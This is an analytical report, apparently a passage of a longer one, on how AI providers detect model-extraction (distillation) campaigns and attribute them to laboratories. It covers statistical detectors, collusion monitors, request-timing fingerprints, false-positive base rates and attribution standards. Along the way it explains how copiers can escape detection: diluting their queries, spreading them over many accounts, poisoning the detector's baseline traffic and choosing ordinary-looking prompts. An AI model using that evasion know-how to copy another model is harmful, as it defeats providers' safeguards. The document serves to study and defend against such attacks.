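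For example, suppose that each embedding is a single number, with cookery questions at 0, data analysis at 2 and poetry at 4, and that two queries at distance d have a similarity of 2^(−d²). Two queries on the same subject then have a similarity of 1, two on neighbouring subjects have 1/16, and one on cookery and one on poetry have almost 0. If the past traffic consists of one question on each subject, the average similarity between its questions is (1/16 + 1/16 + 0) / 3, or about 0.042.

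If the incoming window has three questions about data analysis, its internal similarity is 1. Each question has similarities of 1/16, 1 and 1/16 to the three past queries, which average 0.375. MMD² is 0.042 + 1 − 2 × 0.375 = 0.29. The table compares this with two other windows.

| Incoming window | Within past traffic | Within the window | Between the two | MMD² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One question on each subject | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.361 | −0.64 |
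| One on cookery, two on data analysis | 0.042 | 0.375 | 0.368 | −0.32 |
| Three on data analysis | 0.042 | 1.000 | 0.375 | 0.29 |

With only three queries per window, the results vary a lot and some are well below zero, but they put the windows in the right order. No single question in the last window is unusual, because the past traffic also includes one about data analysis. The window stands out only because all three of its questions are about the same topic. The second window shows how one unrelated question from another customer can weaken the signal.

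The detector sets its threshold without any examples of attacks. It draws two samples from past harmless traffic, calculates the MMD² between them, and repeats this 1,000 times. The threshold is the value that 95% of the results fall below. This is useful because a provider usually has plenty of past traffic but doesn't know what the next copying method will look like.

A threshold set in this way should flag about 5% of harmless windows. When the researchers compared each incoming window with one sample of past traffic, the false-positive rate was 5.3%. In their main tests, they compared each window with 20 samples and averaged the results, which removed most of the random variation and lowered the rate to 0.3%.

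### How well the test works

The researchers tested the detector on fourteen pairs of attacker and normal queries, covering four known copying methods. They mixed the two kinds of query in different proportions and ran every test three times. The table compares MMD with two other methods adapted to the same windows. One of them uses Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far each query is from the centre of normal traffic, and averages it over the window.

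| Attacker's share of the window | MMD | Mahalanobis | Adapted PRADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (false positives) | 0.3% | 14.2% | 7.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% | 70.5% | 18.9% |
| 10% | 93.7% | 83.2% | 25.4% |
| 25% | 100% | 91.9% | 58.2% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 77.8% |

Mahalanobis distance finds more of the most diluted attacks, but it also flags about one harmless window in seven, which would be far too many on a busy service.

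The average of 59.0% combines very different results. When attackers used a recognisable template, MMD caught every window in which they supplied 5% of the queries. When they used text from Wikipedia and the normal users asked factual questions from two academic collections, it caught only 4% of such windows. Detection therefore depends heavily on how closely the copier's subjects match those of ordinary customers. Copiers can also choose their queries to look more ordinary. In one test, this reduced detection at the 5% level from 84% to 70%, but also lowered the copied model's accuracy from 76% to 67%.

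The detector also works better on larger windows. On five of the pairs, it caught 74.4% of windows with 5% attacker traffic when each contained 1,500 queries, but only 1.2% when each contained 100. This is a problem for a provider that wants to check accounts one at a time. The average account in Anthropic's February cases sent about 670 queries in total, too few to fill a 1,500-query window.

Combining everyone's traffic doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker's share becomes too small. If Claude had received 300 million requests on Alibaba's busiest day, the campaign's nearly 3 million would have been about 1% of them, well below the lowest share tested. A provider would first have to sort the traffic into smaller groups, perhaps by network or client software, or work out which accounts belong together.

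The detector also relies on past traffic being free of attacker queries. In a test where attacker queries made up 5% of the past traffic, the detector flagged 62.7% of harmless windows and only 0.3% of windows with the same share of attacker queries. Its baseline for normal traffic included the attacker queries, so windows without them appeared abnormal. A provider that sets the threshold during an undiscovered attack could have this problem without knowing it.

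### How the test data differ from live traffic

For thirteen of the fourteen pairs, the "normal" queries came from academic datasets, such as film reviews, news articles and questions about short passages of text. Only one pair used real conversations with a chatbot, limited to those about medicine. In many of the tests, the detector therefore had to tell one uniform collection of text from another, such as film reviews from sentences based on Wikipedia. Traffic on a commercial API is much more varied and includes code, long conversations, many languages and the output of other programs.

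Live traffic also changes. The researchers used 80% of each normal dataset to set the threshold and the other 20% to measure false positives, so the harmless test queries were bound to resemble the past traffic. A real provider gains customers, releases features and gets more homework questions before exams, any of which could push a harmless window over the threshold. Liu, Guo and Dong therefore recommend recalibrating regularly, although each update could let attacker queries into the past traffic.

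The 0.3% false-positive rate is based on only about six false positives among 2,100 harmless windows, with 50 windows for each pair in each of the three runs. Many of these windows came from the same datasets, so they are not independent tests. False positives were rare under these conditions, but a provider can't tell from this figure whether to expect 0.3% or 1% on live traffic.

MMD also measures only whether traffic is different, which can happen for many reasons besides copying. For example, a Brazilian bank that starts using Claude to sort complaints in Portuguese might get a very high score in its first window.

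### Why most flagged accounts may be innocent

A detector with a low false-positive rate can still flag mostly honest customers, because they far outnumber the accounts that are copying the model. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, of which 2,000 are copying its model. A detector that catches 95% of those accounts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest would flag 1,900 copiers and 4,990 honest customers.

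| | Hostile accounts | Harmless accounts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,900 | 4,990 | 6,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 993,010 | 993,110 |
| Total | 2,000 | 998,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,900 of the 6,890 flagged accounts are hostile, or about 28%. If the provider banned every flagged account, it would lose nearly 5,000 honest customers. If only 200 accounts were hostile, the detector would catch 190 of them and still flag about 5,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 4% of the flagged accounts would be hostile.

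In October 2026, Anthropic claimed a false-positive rate of less than 0.1% for its new safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. In the example, a rate of 0.1% would mean that 998 harmless accounts were flagged and about 66% of flags were correct, which is much better but still not enough to accuse anyone.

A small false-alarm rate per request or per test can add up to a much larger one per customer. If a filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless requests, a developer who sends 5,000 requests can expect about five refusals. If a test checks an honest company's account once a day, with an independent 0.3% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is about 9%. In practice, the false alarms would probably fall repeatedly on a few customers with unusual work.

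A second check can reduce false flags. The Tribune reports that Anthropic's classifier works in two stages. If a second check confirmed 90% of the hostile accounts in the example and 5% of the harmless ones, 1,710 hostile accounts and about 250 harmless ones would remain, so 87% of the remaining flags would be right. This works only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first. If both examine the text of the prompts, a customer whose honest work looks like copying may fail both, so payment records or the account's history would make a better second check.

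The detection rate is harder to measure than the false-positive rate because a provider doesn't know about the campaigns it has missed. Anthropic reports a 90 to 99% drop in harvested data, but this presumably covers only the traffic it has identified as distillation, so the figures from before and after the drop would both leave out undetected campaigns.

### Lawful users who look like copiers

Teams that run benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) produce almost every sign on Anthropic's list. A team might open a new account, send 12,000 questions about maths, law and medicine in one night, and stop. Every prompt would use the same template and ask the model to reason step by step, because models often score better that way. The team might also ask the model to grade the answers against a rubric.

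The prompts may help to show that a team is evaluating a model rather than copying it, since many benchmarks are public and a provider can check whether the prompts match one. An evaluation team also tends to repeat its questions whenever a new model comes out, while a distiller gains more from asking new questions. Neither check works well for a company with a private benchmark that it has used only once.

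Synthetic-data projects are harder to judge. A company that makes hospital software might ask for 50,000 invented patient letters to test its system without using real ones. Another might ask for 50,000 labelled customer complaints to train a small program that sorts its mail. A laboratory building a rival chatbot could send either set of prompts. The three differ in how they use the answers, which the endpoint's log does not record.

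Queries from academic studies can match even the more unusual patterns. A political scientist measuring censorship might ask a model the same 200 questions about dissidents and party leaders in five languages. Researchers who study whether a model's stated reasoning is honest need thousands of examples of that reasoning. Security researchers may even try to extract hidden reasoning, as one team did in July 2026 when it got three companies' models to write theirs out.

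A provider can ask a flagged customer what the queries are for. A benchmarking team can usually name its test and point to earlier results, and a university group may have an ethics approval or a published plan. A copier can invent an explanation, but the provider can check it against the queries. For example, 30,000 requests for computer code would not fit a claim to be testing a model's medical knowledge.

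The provider can also choose a response that does less harm if the suspicion is wrong, such as limiting an account's usage while it investigates. Some penalties are harder on honest customers. Anthropic's measures include charging repeat offenders for blocked queries, so a benchmarking team that the classifier misjudged several times could pay for answers it never received.

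## Can queries alone link accounts that look unrelated?

A provider can question a suspicious customer, but if someone copies a model through thousands of accounts, each account may look ordinary on its own. If payment, device and network records don't connect the accounts, the provider has only the queries to link them.

Queries alone can sometimes link accounts. Anthropic linked the accounts in Alibaba's campaign of more than 151 million exchanges by the one fixed prompt they all used, according to Khilar's October 2026 preprint, *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*. The preprint deals mainly with a harder case, in which the accounts may have nothing in common except the subjects they ask about.

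The preprint is by a single independent researcher, and its data come from consumer chats rather than an API. It counts each hashed (scrambled) network address as an account, so students who share a university's address would count as one account, and someone who chats from home and from the office would count as two.

### From single accounts to a group

Each week, Khilar's monitor searches for a group of accounts whose queries are unusual in the same way. It starts by turning every query into an embedding and combining each account's embeddings into a topic fingerprint, a summary of the subjects that recur in its queries.

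The monitor then compares each fingerprint with the previous four weeks of traffic, so a subject that is always popular doesn't make an account look unusual. Because the four-week window moves forward every week, the comparison also allows for slow changes in what people ask about.

The remainder is each account's deviation from normal traffic. Suppose there are only three subjects, and the table shows how many percentage points each account's share of queries on a subject is above or below last month's average.

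| | Maths | Cookery | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account A | +20 | −10 | −10 |
| Account B | +4 | −2 | −2 |
| Account C | −10 | +30 | −20 |

A deviates five times as much as B, but in exactly the same direction. Cosine similarity measures how closely two accounts' directions match. It multiplies the two accounts' entries subject by subject, adds the results and divides the sum by the product of the two rows' lengths. For A and B, the sum is 80 + 20 + 20 = 120 and the product of the lengths is also 120, so the similarity is 1, the highest possible value. For A and C, it is about −0.33.

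The most reliable version of the monitor uses only these directions. An earlier version also used the size of each deviation, so one harmless person who asked only about chemistry homework could dominate the result. The monitor calculates the similarity of every pair of accounts, finds the strongest common direction in the resulting table, and picks out the accounts that contribute most to it.

Finally, it gives this group a score, which is high if the group concentrates on a broad subject without sending many near-identical queries. Fifty accounts that send different maths problems would score higher than fifty that paste in the same one. The monitor raises an alarm if the score is above about 99% of the scores from past weeks.

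Khilar used whole past weeks for this comparison because harmless accounts also form groups. The textbook shortcut of building artificial weeks from randomly drawn accounts breaks up those groups and makes the threshold too low. Thresholds also go out of date. When Khilar set them once, on early weeks, they produced false alarms in 12% of later harmless samples instead of the intended 1%.

### Results on chat logs

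Khilar developed the monitor on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The development data contain about one million messages from 98,331 addresses over 56 weeks, and Khilar used the last 24 weeks for testing. In each test, Khilar replaced 50 ordinary accounts with 50 colluding ones. The colluding accounts sent a total of about 1,640 queries a week, or about 33 each, so none was busier than a typical user. Their prompts came from public datasets, such as a large set of generated maths problems.

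Khilar changed the monitor after seeing results from those 24 weeks, which probably made the results look better than they should. To correct for this, Khilar froze the design and ran it once on 17 later weeks that had not been used in any decision.

On these untouched weeks, three versions of the monitor caught 86%, 97% and 100% of the maths campaigns. False alarms occurred in just under 2% of harmless samples, about twice the intended rate. Monitors that look at one account at a time caught at most 1% of campaigns, but Khilar tested them only on the development weeks. The table gives results from those weeks for an early version of Khilar's monitor and two alternatives.

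| What the colluding accounts sent | Khilar's early version | Maximum mean discrepancy | One account at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 93% | 60% | 1% or less |
| Programming tasks | 62% | 32% | 0% |
| Instructions on many subjects | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Nothing (false alarms) | 0.7% | 11.6% | 5.3% |

The third row is a serious limitation, because real campaigns can be broad. DeepSeek's queries to Claude covered many kinds of task.

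In Khilar's test, maximum mean discrepancy, which compares a whole window of queries with past traffic, gave false alarms 11.6% of the time, although its threshold should have allowed only 1%. The rate was 0.3% in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, which took its harmless test queries from the same datasets as its past traffic. Khilar's harmless queries came from later weeks than the past traffic, when both the number of users and their interests had changed. The two studies also used different embedding models and window sizes, so Khilar's test is not an exact repeat of the earlier one, but it suggests that the 0.3% rate may not hold on live traffic.

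Maximum mean discrepancy may still be worth using. Khilar also tested each detector with an idealised threshold, set using the harmless weeks in the test itself so that exactly 1% of them would trigger an alarm. With this threshold, maximum mean discrepancy caught 58% of the maths campaigns, while Khilar's early version caught 80%. Across all possible thresholds, maximum mean discrepancy was slightly better than the early version at ranking weeks with a campaign above weeks without one. Its main weakness was that a threshold set on past weeks did not work in later ones.

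These rates are uncertain because the tests cover few weeks. In one development test, the direction-based version had no false alarms in 960 harmless samples. If those samples were independent, the true rate would probably be below 3/960, or 0.3%. But they came from only 24 weeks, and samples from the same week share accounts and topics. Treating each week as one observation raises the limit to 3/24, or about 12%.

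Khilar wrote down 184 predictions before running the experiments and published the outcomes, including the 74 predictions that failed. This makes selective reporting less likely, though no outside body recorded when Khilar made the predictions. Attackers can lower the detection rate by adapting to such monitors, but a small model learned at most 42% as much from any campaign that escaped all of Khilar's detectors as from an easily detected one.

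### Harmless groups that act together

According to Khilar, the main obstacle is benign coordination, in which harmless accounts send similar queries. Before an exam, hundreds of students may ask about the same problems, and a company's scripts may send similar prompts from several accounts. A monitor that looks for the most unusual group each week will always find one, even if every group is harmless. It can detect a campaign only if the campaign stands out more than the most distinctive harmless group.

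One group of harmless accounts can be enough to hide a campaign. Khilar simulated 100 accounts sending images to a classifier, 20 of which were colluding. Adding one tight group of harmless accounts to each window cut detection from 100% to zero.

The amount of coordination also changes over time. Khilar measured the strongest common direction among the accounts, then shuffled the queries between accounts and measured it again. In the development weeks, the real value was only 1.14 times the shuffled value, so ordinary users were barely more coordinated than chance. In the untouched weeks, it was 2.22 times the shuffled value. A provider would have to measure this on its own traffic, and Khilar had no access to a provider's logs.

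Two mathematical results show how much harmless groups can limit detection. Suppose a harmless group behaves exactly as the copiers would in 20% of weeks, and the provider accepts false alarms in 1% of harmless weeks. In 1,000 harmless weeks, the group would behave this way in 200, and the monitor would raise ten false alarms. Even if all ten fell in those 200 weeks, the monitor would flag only 5% of them. A week with the real campaign looks the same as one of those 200 weeks, so the monitor can't catch the campaign more than 5% of the time.

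In general, if such a group appears in a share p of weeks, the detection rate cannot exceed the false-alarm rate divided by p. This limit applies to every test that uses the same queries, so a better algorithm can't raise it. The provider could raise the limit to 25% by accepting a 5% false-alarm rate. It could also look for evidence outside the queries that separates the group from the copiers.

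The limit holds only if the harmless group behaves exactly like the campaign. If their behaviour differs even slightly, evidence builds up each week. With the best possible test, the average time to detection is about ln(1/α) / D weeks, where α is the accepted false-alarm rate and D is the statistical divergence, a measure of how much evidence a typical week of the campaign provides.

For example, suppose a monitor records only whether each week's score is high or low, and 10% of harmless weeks have a high score. If a fraction q of campaign weeks have a high score, then D = q ln(q/0.1) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/0.9). The table gives the average wait for a false-alarm rate of 1%.

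| Campaign weeks with a high score | D | Average time to detection |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.51 | 9 weeks |
| 30% | 0.15 | 30 weeks |
| 20% | 0.04 | 104 weeks |
| 10% | 0 | Never |

Halving D doubles the wait. The formula assumes that the campaign continues unchanged and that the weeks are independent, and both assumptions are optimistic for a campaign that keeps replacing banned accounts. A practical version of the method took about three weeks to detect even an obvious campaign.

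*Inference-Layer Security* (2026) also treats detection as slow. Its simulation of distillation over many accounts uses a median detection delay of about 90 days, because the sessions look much like those of ordinary users, such as someone diligently studying a subject on their own. The figure seems to be assumed rather than measured, so it adds little support to Khilar's results.

### A benchmark raises the same alarm

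Khilar also had small groups of harmless accounts run GSM8K, a standard test of school maths. Groups of three and ten accounts triggered the early version of the monitor in 79 to 80% of the development weeks, about as often as distillation did. They triggered it in 87 to 88% of the untouched weeks, compared with 86% for the maths campaign.

An alarm therefore does almost nothing to distinguish a benchmark from a copying campaign. An investigator who thought a benchmark was three times as likely before the alarm should still think so afterwards. The version that compares only directions flagged every ten-account benchmark but only 34% of the three-account ones, so group size matters too. The result also depends on the benchmark. In the development weeks, accounts running MMLU, which covers many subjects, set off the alarm only 2 to 7% of the time.

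The monitor reacts to any group that concentrates on a subject ordinary users rarely ask about. Khilar had designed the score to recognise generated training data, which covers a subject evenly and contains few duplicates. In the experiments, however, the monitor caught 94% of campaigns that used maths questions written by people and only 79% of those that used generated ones.

Queries about the same subject don't show that accounts are under common control. Two hundred students with the same homework have no common operator, and ten benchmarking accounts may share an operator who has no plan to copy the model. An alarm gives investigators a list of accounts to examine, but if they report it as proof of a single campaign, they may falsely accuse unrelated people of working together.

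Writing style is an unreliable sign of who controls an account. *PromptPrint* (2026) tested whether people can be recognised by their prompts and found that style differs between people but also changes with the task. The same user might write short commands with many numbers when asking for code, and longer sentences when asking a factual question. Style alone identified the right user only 24.9% of the time. It would probably help even less with a distillation campaign, where the text often comes from a script or a dataset.

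*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar limit for a different attack. Accounts that pool their answers can produce the same request logs as unrelated users, so a provider needs further evidence, such as reliable links between identities, to tell them apart.

### A few accounts among thousands

Khilar's colluding accounts made up between 14% and 50% of the accounts in each sample. On a service with 100,000 active accounts, 50 colluders would be 0.05%. When colluders were 2.5% of accounts or fewer, every detector Khilar tested either missed too many campaigns or raised too many false alarms.

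To see why, Khilar kept the campaign the same and added more ordinary accounts. The table shows how often the early version of the monitor, using idealised thresholds, found the campaign.

| Accounts in the sample | Share colluding | Campaigns found |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 20% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 80% |
| 2,500 | 2% | 42% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 15% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 0% |

When Khilar specified the 50 accounts to score, their score was above the threshold in every test, even among 10,000 accounts. So the queries still contained a signal, but the monitor was selecting other groups instead. These samples combined accounts from different weeks, which breaks up harmless groups that were active at the same time, so detection would probably be harder in a real week with 10,000 accounts.

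A version that scored up to 20 candidate groups found 93 to 100% of undisguised campaigns in samples of up to 10,000 accounts, again with idealised thresholds. With a threshold a provider could set in practice, its false-alarm rate was at best 5%.

Comparing accounts in pairs has a similar problem. *FDINet* (2023), an early study of colluding clients, looks for accounts whose queries deviate in similar ways, and Khilar describes its method as a test of pairs. A service with 100,000 accounts has about five billion pairs, so even a test that wrongly linked one pair in a million would produce about 5,000 false links.

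### Starting from accounts already known

The search becomes much easier if metadata has already identified part of the campaign. Khilar gave the monitor 15 of the 50 colluding accounts (30%) and added the 50 accounts whose deviations were most similar to theirs. This recovered 96 to 100% of the colluders in samples of 2,500 to 10,000 accounts. The monitor no longer had to determine which unusual group was the campaign, and harmless groups interested in other subjects did not interfere.

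This is probably the most useful result for an investigator, but the conditions were favourable. The thresholds were idealised, and Khilar knew the size of the campaign, whereas a provider would not know whether to stop after 50 accounts or 500. Only 35 colluders were left to find, so at least 15 of the 50 added accounts were harmless, unless the 50 included the original 15.

Queries can also divide a group of accounts that metadata has made too large. Suppose a payment card links 300 accounts, all opened by one broker for different buyers. If 40 of them send maths problems and the rest have nothing in common, the 40 may belong to one buyer. The card supports a link to the broker, and the queries suggest which accounts to examine together. Before adding an account to the campaign, the investigator should look for evidence besides the shared subject, such as a login from a device used by another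 account in the group.

### What the timing adds

Request timing can provide some of this extra evidence. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026), a follow-up from November, uses only the account, the time each request arrived and the time its answer ended. The method depends on the dispatcher, the part of a client program that chooses the account for each request.

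Suppose eight copies of a program share 40 accounts. Each copy sends a request, waits for the answer, then sends another, perhaps from a different account. Individual accounts switch between busy and idle, but together they never have more than eight requests in progress. The number in progress would vary much more with 40 independent users.

Khilar measures this by dividing the variance of the total number of requests in progress by the sum of the variances for the individual accounts. The ratio is 1 for independent accounts. If each of the eight copies is busy 80% of the time and picks among 40 accounts at random, the total has a variance of 8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 1.28. Each copy has a 2% chance of using a given account, so the variance for one account is 8 × 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.157, and the sum over all 40 is about 6.27. The ratio is 1.28 / 6.27, or about 0.2, which suggests that the accounts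 are taking turns.

In a live test with 742 accounts, Khilar revealed a fifth of each group's accounts and ranked the others by how well their timing matched the group's. For four kinds of dispatcher, a randomly chosen member of the group ranked above a randomly chosen outsider 92 to 100% of the time after 20 minutes. Other kinds were harder to trace. Even in a ranking this good, many innocent accounts can appear near the top. In an earlier test, the same measure was 97%, but among the top-ranked accounts, taking as many as the group contained, only 72% belonged to the group.

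The group that the method ranked best, with a score of 100%, represented a legitimate company that spread its work over ten accounts. Timing can show that accounts share a program, which is better evidence of common control than a shared subject, but not what the program is for. Khilar also found two groups, of 46 and 56 accounts, in a public log from the AI hosting service Chutes. The accounts in each group had sent almost equal numbers of requests, as they would if a program were using them in rotation. The timing could not show whether this was copying, resale or an ordinary business.

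A provider can also run an experiment by secretly tossing a coin for each request and, on heads, delaying the end of the answer by 150 milliseconds. If the same program then sends its next request through another account, that request will tend to arrive later after heads than after tails. The delay will not affect when unrelated users send their requests.

To check whether a difference could be due to chance, the provider reassigns the heads and tails on its own computer many times. If none of 1,999 reassignments produces a difference as large as the real one, the p-value is 1/2,000, or 0.0005. Khilar linked several groups at this level, while none of 50 groups of simulated independent users had a p-value below 0.01. The legitimate company's accounts also showed a link, so a link is evidence of a shared program but not of copying.

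A larger intervention has the same weakness. In a simulation, Khilar limited the traffic of suspect accounts during randomly chosen weeks and checked whether the work moved elsewhere. The test detected every campaign that moved its work to accounts the provider had not yet flagged. It also gave a false positive 82 to 98% of the time for a harmless team whose software automatically switched accounts.

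A provider that only wants to protect its model may not need to link accounts. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) proposes a way of generating answers so that each account sees the model's normal behaviour, but answers to different accounts are statistically dependent. A copier who adds accounts then learns less from the extra answers. In tests, models trained on the collected answers performed worse, while ordinary users still got good answers. The method would not identify anyone, so it would not help an investigator find out who was collecting the answers.

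## How is a campaign tied to a named organisation?

Timing can show that one program uses 40 accounts, but not who employs the person running it. To name an organisation, investigators have to link accounts and addresses to people, and those people to an employer or a client. Most of their methods come from investigations of computer break-ins and need some adapting for an endpoint that nobody has broken into.

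### Four parts of an attack

*The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* (Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz, 2013), a report for the US Department of Defense, breaks an attack down into events. In each event, an adversary uses a capability, such as a piece of malware, over some infrastructure against a victim. These four features form the corners of a diamond-shaped diagram. Analysts give each feature its own confidence value, so they can record high confidence about which server an attacker used and low confidence about who the attacker was. The table applies the model to a distillation campaign.

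| Feature | In a distillation campaign | What the provider usually knows |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | The provider and its endpoint | Almost everything |
| Capability | The script and the prompts it sends | The prompts, but not the script |
| Infrastructure | Accounts, payment cards, relays and rented servers | The last link in the chain |
| Adversary | Whoever runs the script, and whoever wants the answers | Often nothing at first |

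Analysts usually don't know who the adversary is when they discover an event. They try to find out by pivoting, which means moving from a known feature to one connected with it. A provider might start with a prompt template, find the accounts that used it, look up the card that paid for them and ask the payment company who holds the card.

Caltagirone and colleagues separate the adversary operator, who carries out the attack, from the adversary customer, who benefits from it. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating the queries themselves, which would make each laboratory both operator and customer. Proof that a laboratory had the answers would support only the claim that it was the customer, since it could have bought them from someone else.

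The model also separates infrastructure that the adversary controls from infrastructure that an intermediary controls, perhaps without knowing about the attack. The victim typically sees only the intermediary, such as a transfer station, and may take it for the adversary. A company's role can also change during a case. The company is the victim when a thief steals its API key, but once the thief sends prompts with the key, the company's account is part of the infrastructure.

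Caltagirone and colleagues record when each event happened partly because evidence loses value with age. A server that a laboratory's staff rented in March may have a different tenant by June.

### From a user name to an employer

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) sorts the questions in an investigation into three layers. At the tactical layer, analysts ask how the attack worked. At the operational layer, they ask how the attacker organised it and what sort of attacker could have done so. At the strategic layer, they ask who was responsible and why. The answers become less certain from the tactical layer to the strategic, because logs record what a program did but analysts have to infer the motive.

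Investigators often link a campaign to an organisation by identifying one person involved in it. Rid and Buchanan describe how Nathaniel Hartley, a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike, followed a hacker who used the name "cpyy". Registration data connected the name to Chen Ping. Chen had put photographs online in a folder called "office", and details in them, including buildings and military hats, led Hartley to the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese army unit.

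Anthropic's cases against DeepSeek and Moonshot also link accounts to individuals, and those individuals to an employer. CrowdStrike published a report on its evidence, but Anthropic has said only that request metadata pointed to these people, without naming them or specifying the metadata. Even with published evidence, Rid and Buchanan caution that a personal link may not be enough on its own. They found that two other security companies, FireEye and Kaspersky, were more sceptical about research into online identities.

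Links to a named organisation often come from carelessness. The operator of Silk Road, a website for selling illegal drugs, advertised it under a user name that he also used in a request for technical help, which included an e-mail address with his real name. An engineer at an AI laboratory might make a similar mistake by testing a script on his own account before moving it to accounts he had bought.

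Rid and Buchanan use the word "aperture" for the range of sources an investigation can draw on. When intruders copied files from the US Defense Department and other bodies in the late 1990s, investigators combined the forensic data with intercepted communications, human sources and old overhead images of suspected buildings. A model provider has its own logs, public information and whatever its partners pass on. It cannot lawfully read a rival's e-mail, though doing so might settle the question quickly.

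Investigators can also be too quick to blame the culprit they expect. In a hypothetical example from Rid and Buchanan, Saudi officials discover that local Shia activists attacked the state oil company, and assume without enough evidence that Iran gave the order. A provider that already suspected DeepSeek might make the same mistake with an address in Hangzhou, where both DeepSeek and Alibaba are based. In serious cases, a separate team can repeat the whole analysis to look for such assumptions.

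### Probability and confidence

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, requires analysts to express how probable a conclusion is with one of seven terms, or with an equivalent from a second approved list.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
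| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

The second is the analyst's confidence, which depends on the quality and quantity of the evidence, the reasoning and the analyst's knowledge of the subject. An analyst can be highly confident that a tossed coin has an even chance of landing heads. After a tip from one former employee, an analyst might judge it very likely that a laboratory ran a campaign but have low confidence in that judgement, because learning that the employee held a grudge could change the conclusion completely. To avoid confusion, the directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

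According to the National Intelligence University, the flawed October 2002 US estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes used confidence language without explaining it. Congress later required reviews of how well analysts expressed uncertainty, and a 2007 version of the directive required them to explain the basis for any confidence level.

In 2018, the same office issued *A Guide to Cyber Attribution*, which ODNI describes as a collection of best practices with "a simple rubric" for cases where the information is incomplete or contradictory. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2025) restates the guide's three levels of confidence. High confidence means investigators believe beyond reasonable doubt that the named party is responsible and see no viable alternative. Moderate confidence means the evidence is clear and convincing but alternatives are possible. Low confidence means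 the evidence points to someone but has significant gaps.

These definitions partly undo the separation in the directive, because "beyond reasonable doubt" describes a probability. Companies also have their own definitions. Sophos, a security company, generally requires several good sources, few assumptions and a low risk of deception for high confidence, and adds that such a judgement can still be wrong. Readers therefore need to know whose scale a writer is using. Anthropic attributed all three February campaigns "with high confidence" but did not define the term.

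### The evidence against three laboratories

Anthropic based its attributions on matching network addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. Partners that had seen the same actors supported the attributions "in some cases", which Anthropic did not identify. It also gave some further evidence for each laboratory, which the table lists alongside other possible explanations.

| Laboratory | Evidence claimed | Another explanation | What an outsider can check |
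|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Synchronised traffic in identical patterns | A reseller's software shared out the requests | Nothing without the logs |
| DeepSeek | Shared payment methods | A broker paid for accounts for several buyers | Nothing without payment records |
| DeepSeek | Metadata traced to specific researchers | The researchers used Claude privately, or someone copied their details | Nothing, because Anthropic did not name them |
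| Moonshot | Metadata matched public profiles of senior staff | Private use, a shared name or copied details | The profiles are public, but Anthropic did not say which ones matched |
| MiniMax | Metadata and infrastructure indicators | Another customer used the same reseller | Nothing, because the indicators are unpublished |
| MiniMax | Timing matched its public product roadmap | Another developer had a similar schedule | The roadmap, but not the dates of the traffic |
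| MiniMax | Nearly half the traffic moved to a new Claude model within 24 hours | Other heavy users also switched at once | Claude's release dates, but Anthropic did not name the model |
| All three, as a group | Matching network addresses | Unrelated users shared a proxy | Nothing without the addresses |
| Unspecified | Partners saw the same actors | Partners relied on Anthropic's own information, or saw the same reseller | Only what the partners publish |

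The links to individuals are probably the strongest evidence, but how strong depends on which metadata matched. A work e-mail address that the user had to confirm would be much better evidence than a name typed into a sign-up form, which proves little. Coincidental matches are also likely in a large search. If an unrelated account had a 1 in 5,000 chance of matching some senior employee's profile, a search of 24,000 accounts would produce about five matches by accident. Requiring two or three details to match would remove nearly all of them.

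Even a correct match may cover only a small part of a campaign. Moonshot allegedly used hundreds of accounts, and Anthropic didn't say how many of them matched Moonshot's staff. If five did, attributing the rest to Moonshot depends on the evidence linking them to those five. A senior engineer at a Chinese laboratory might also use Claude for his own programming, in breach of Anthropic's rules, and have nothing to do with a collection script. Such private use could explain the accounts that led Anthropic to Moonshot, though it could not plausibly explain 3.4 million exchanges.

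The case against MiniMax is different because Anthropic mentioned no individuals. Its timing evidence also needs to be compared with how often a launch would follow a burst of queries by chance. If ten laboratories each release a model every three months, there will be a release about every nine days, so an investigator who looks for a launch soon after a burst will nearly always find one. The match would be much stronger evidence if other evidence had already pointed to MiniMax.

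Anthropic had an unusually good opportunity to test its attribution, because it detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model being trained. It could have written down the suspect, the expected release date and the skills the new model should have gained, then given this prediction to an outside party. A correct prediction would have been stronger evidence than a match found afterwards. Anthropic says it confirmed the timing against the roadmap, but does not say whether it had identified MiniMax before doing so.

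Some later evidence makes Anthropic's claims more plausible. The September 2026 advisory from NSA, CISA and FBI lists DeepSeek among the companies running distillation campaigns, and OpenAI tied part of a July campaign to people associated with Moonshot. However, a laboratory that copied one model in July did not necessarily copy another before February, and the agencies may have relied partly on Anthropic's own findings.

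### Combining the clues

A calculation shows how much the attribution depends on whether the clues are independent. Suppose a provider suspects one laboratory, but 50 other organisations are equally plausible before it looks at the clues. The provider could reasonably put the initial odds that the laboratory ran the campaign at 1 to 50, a probability of about 2%.

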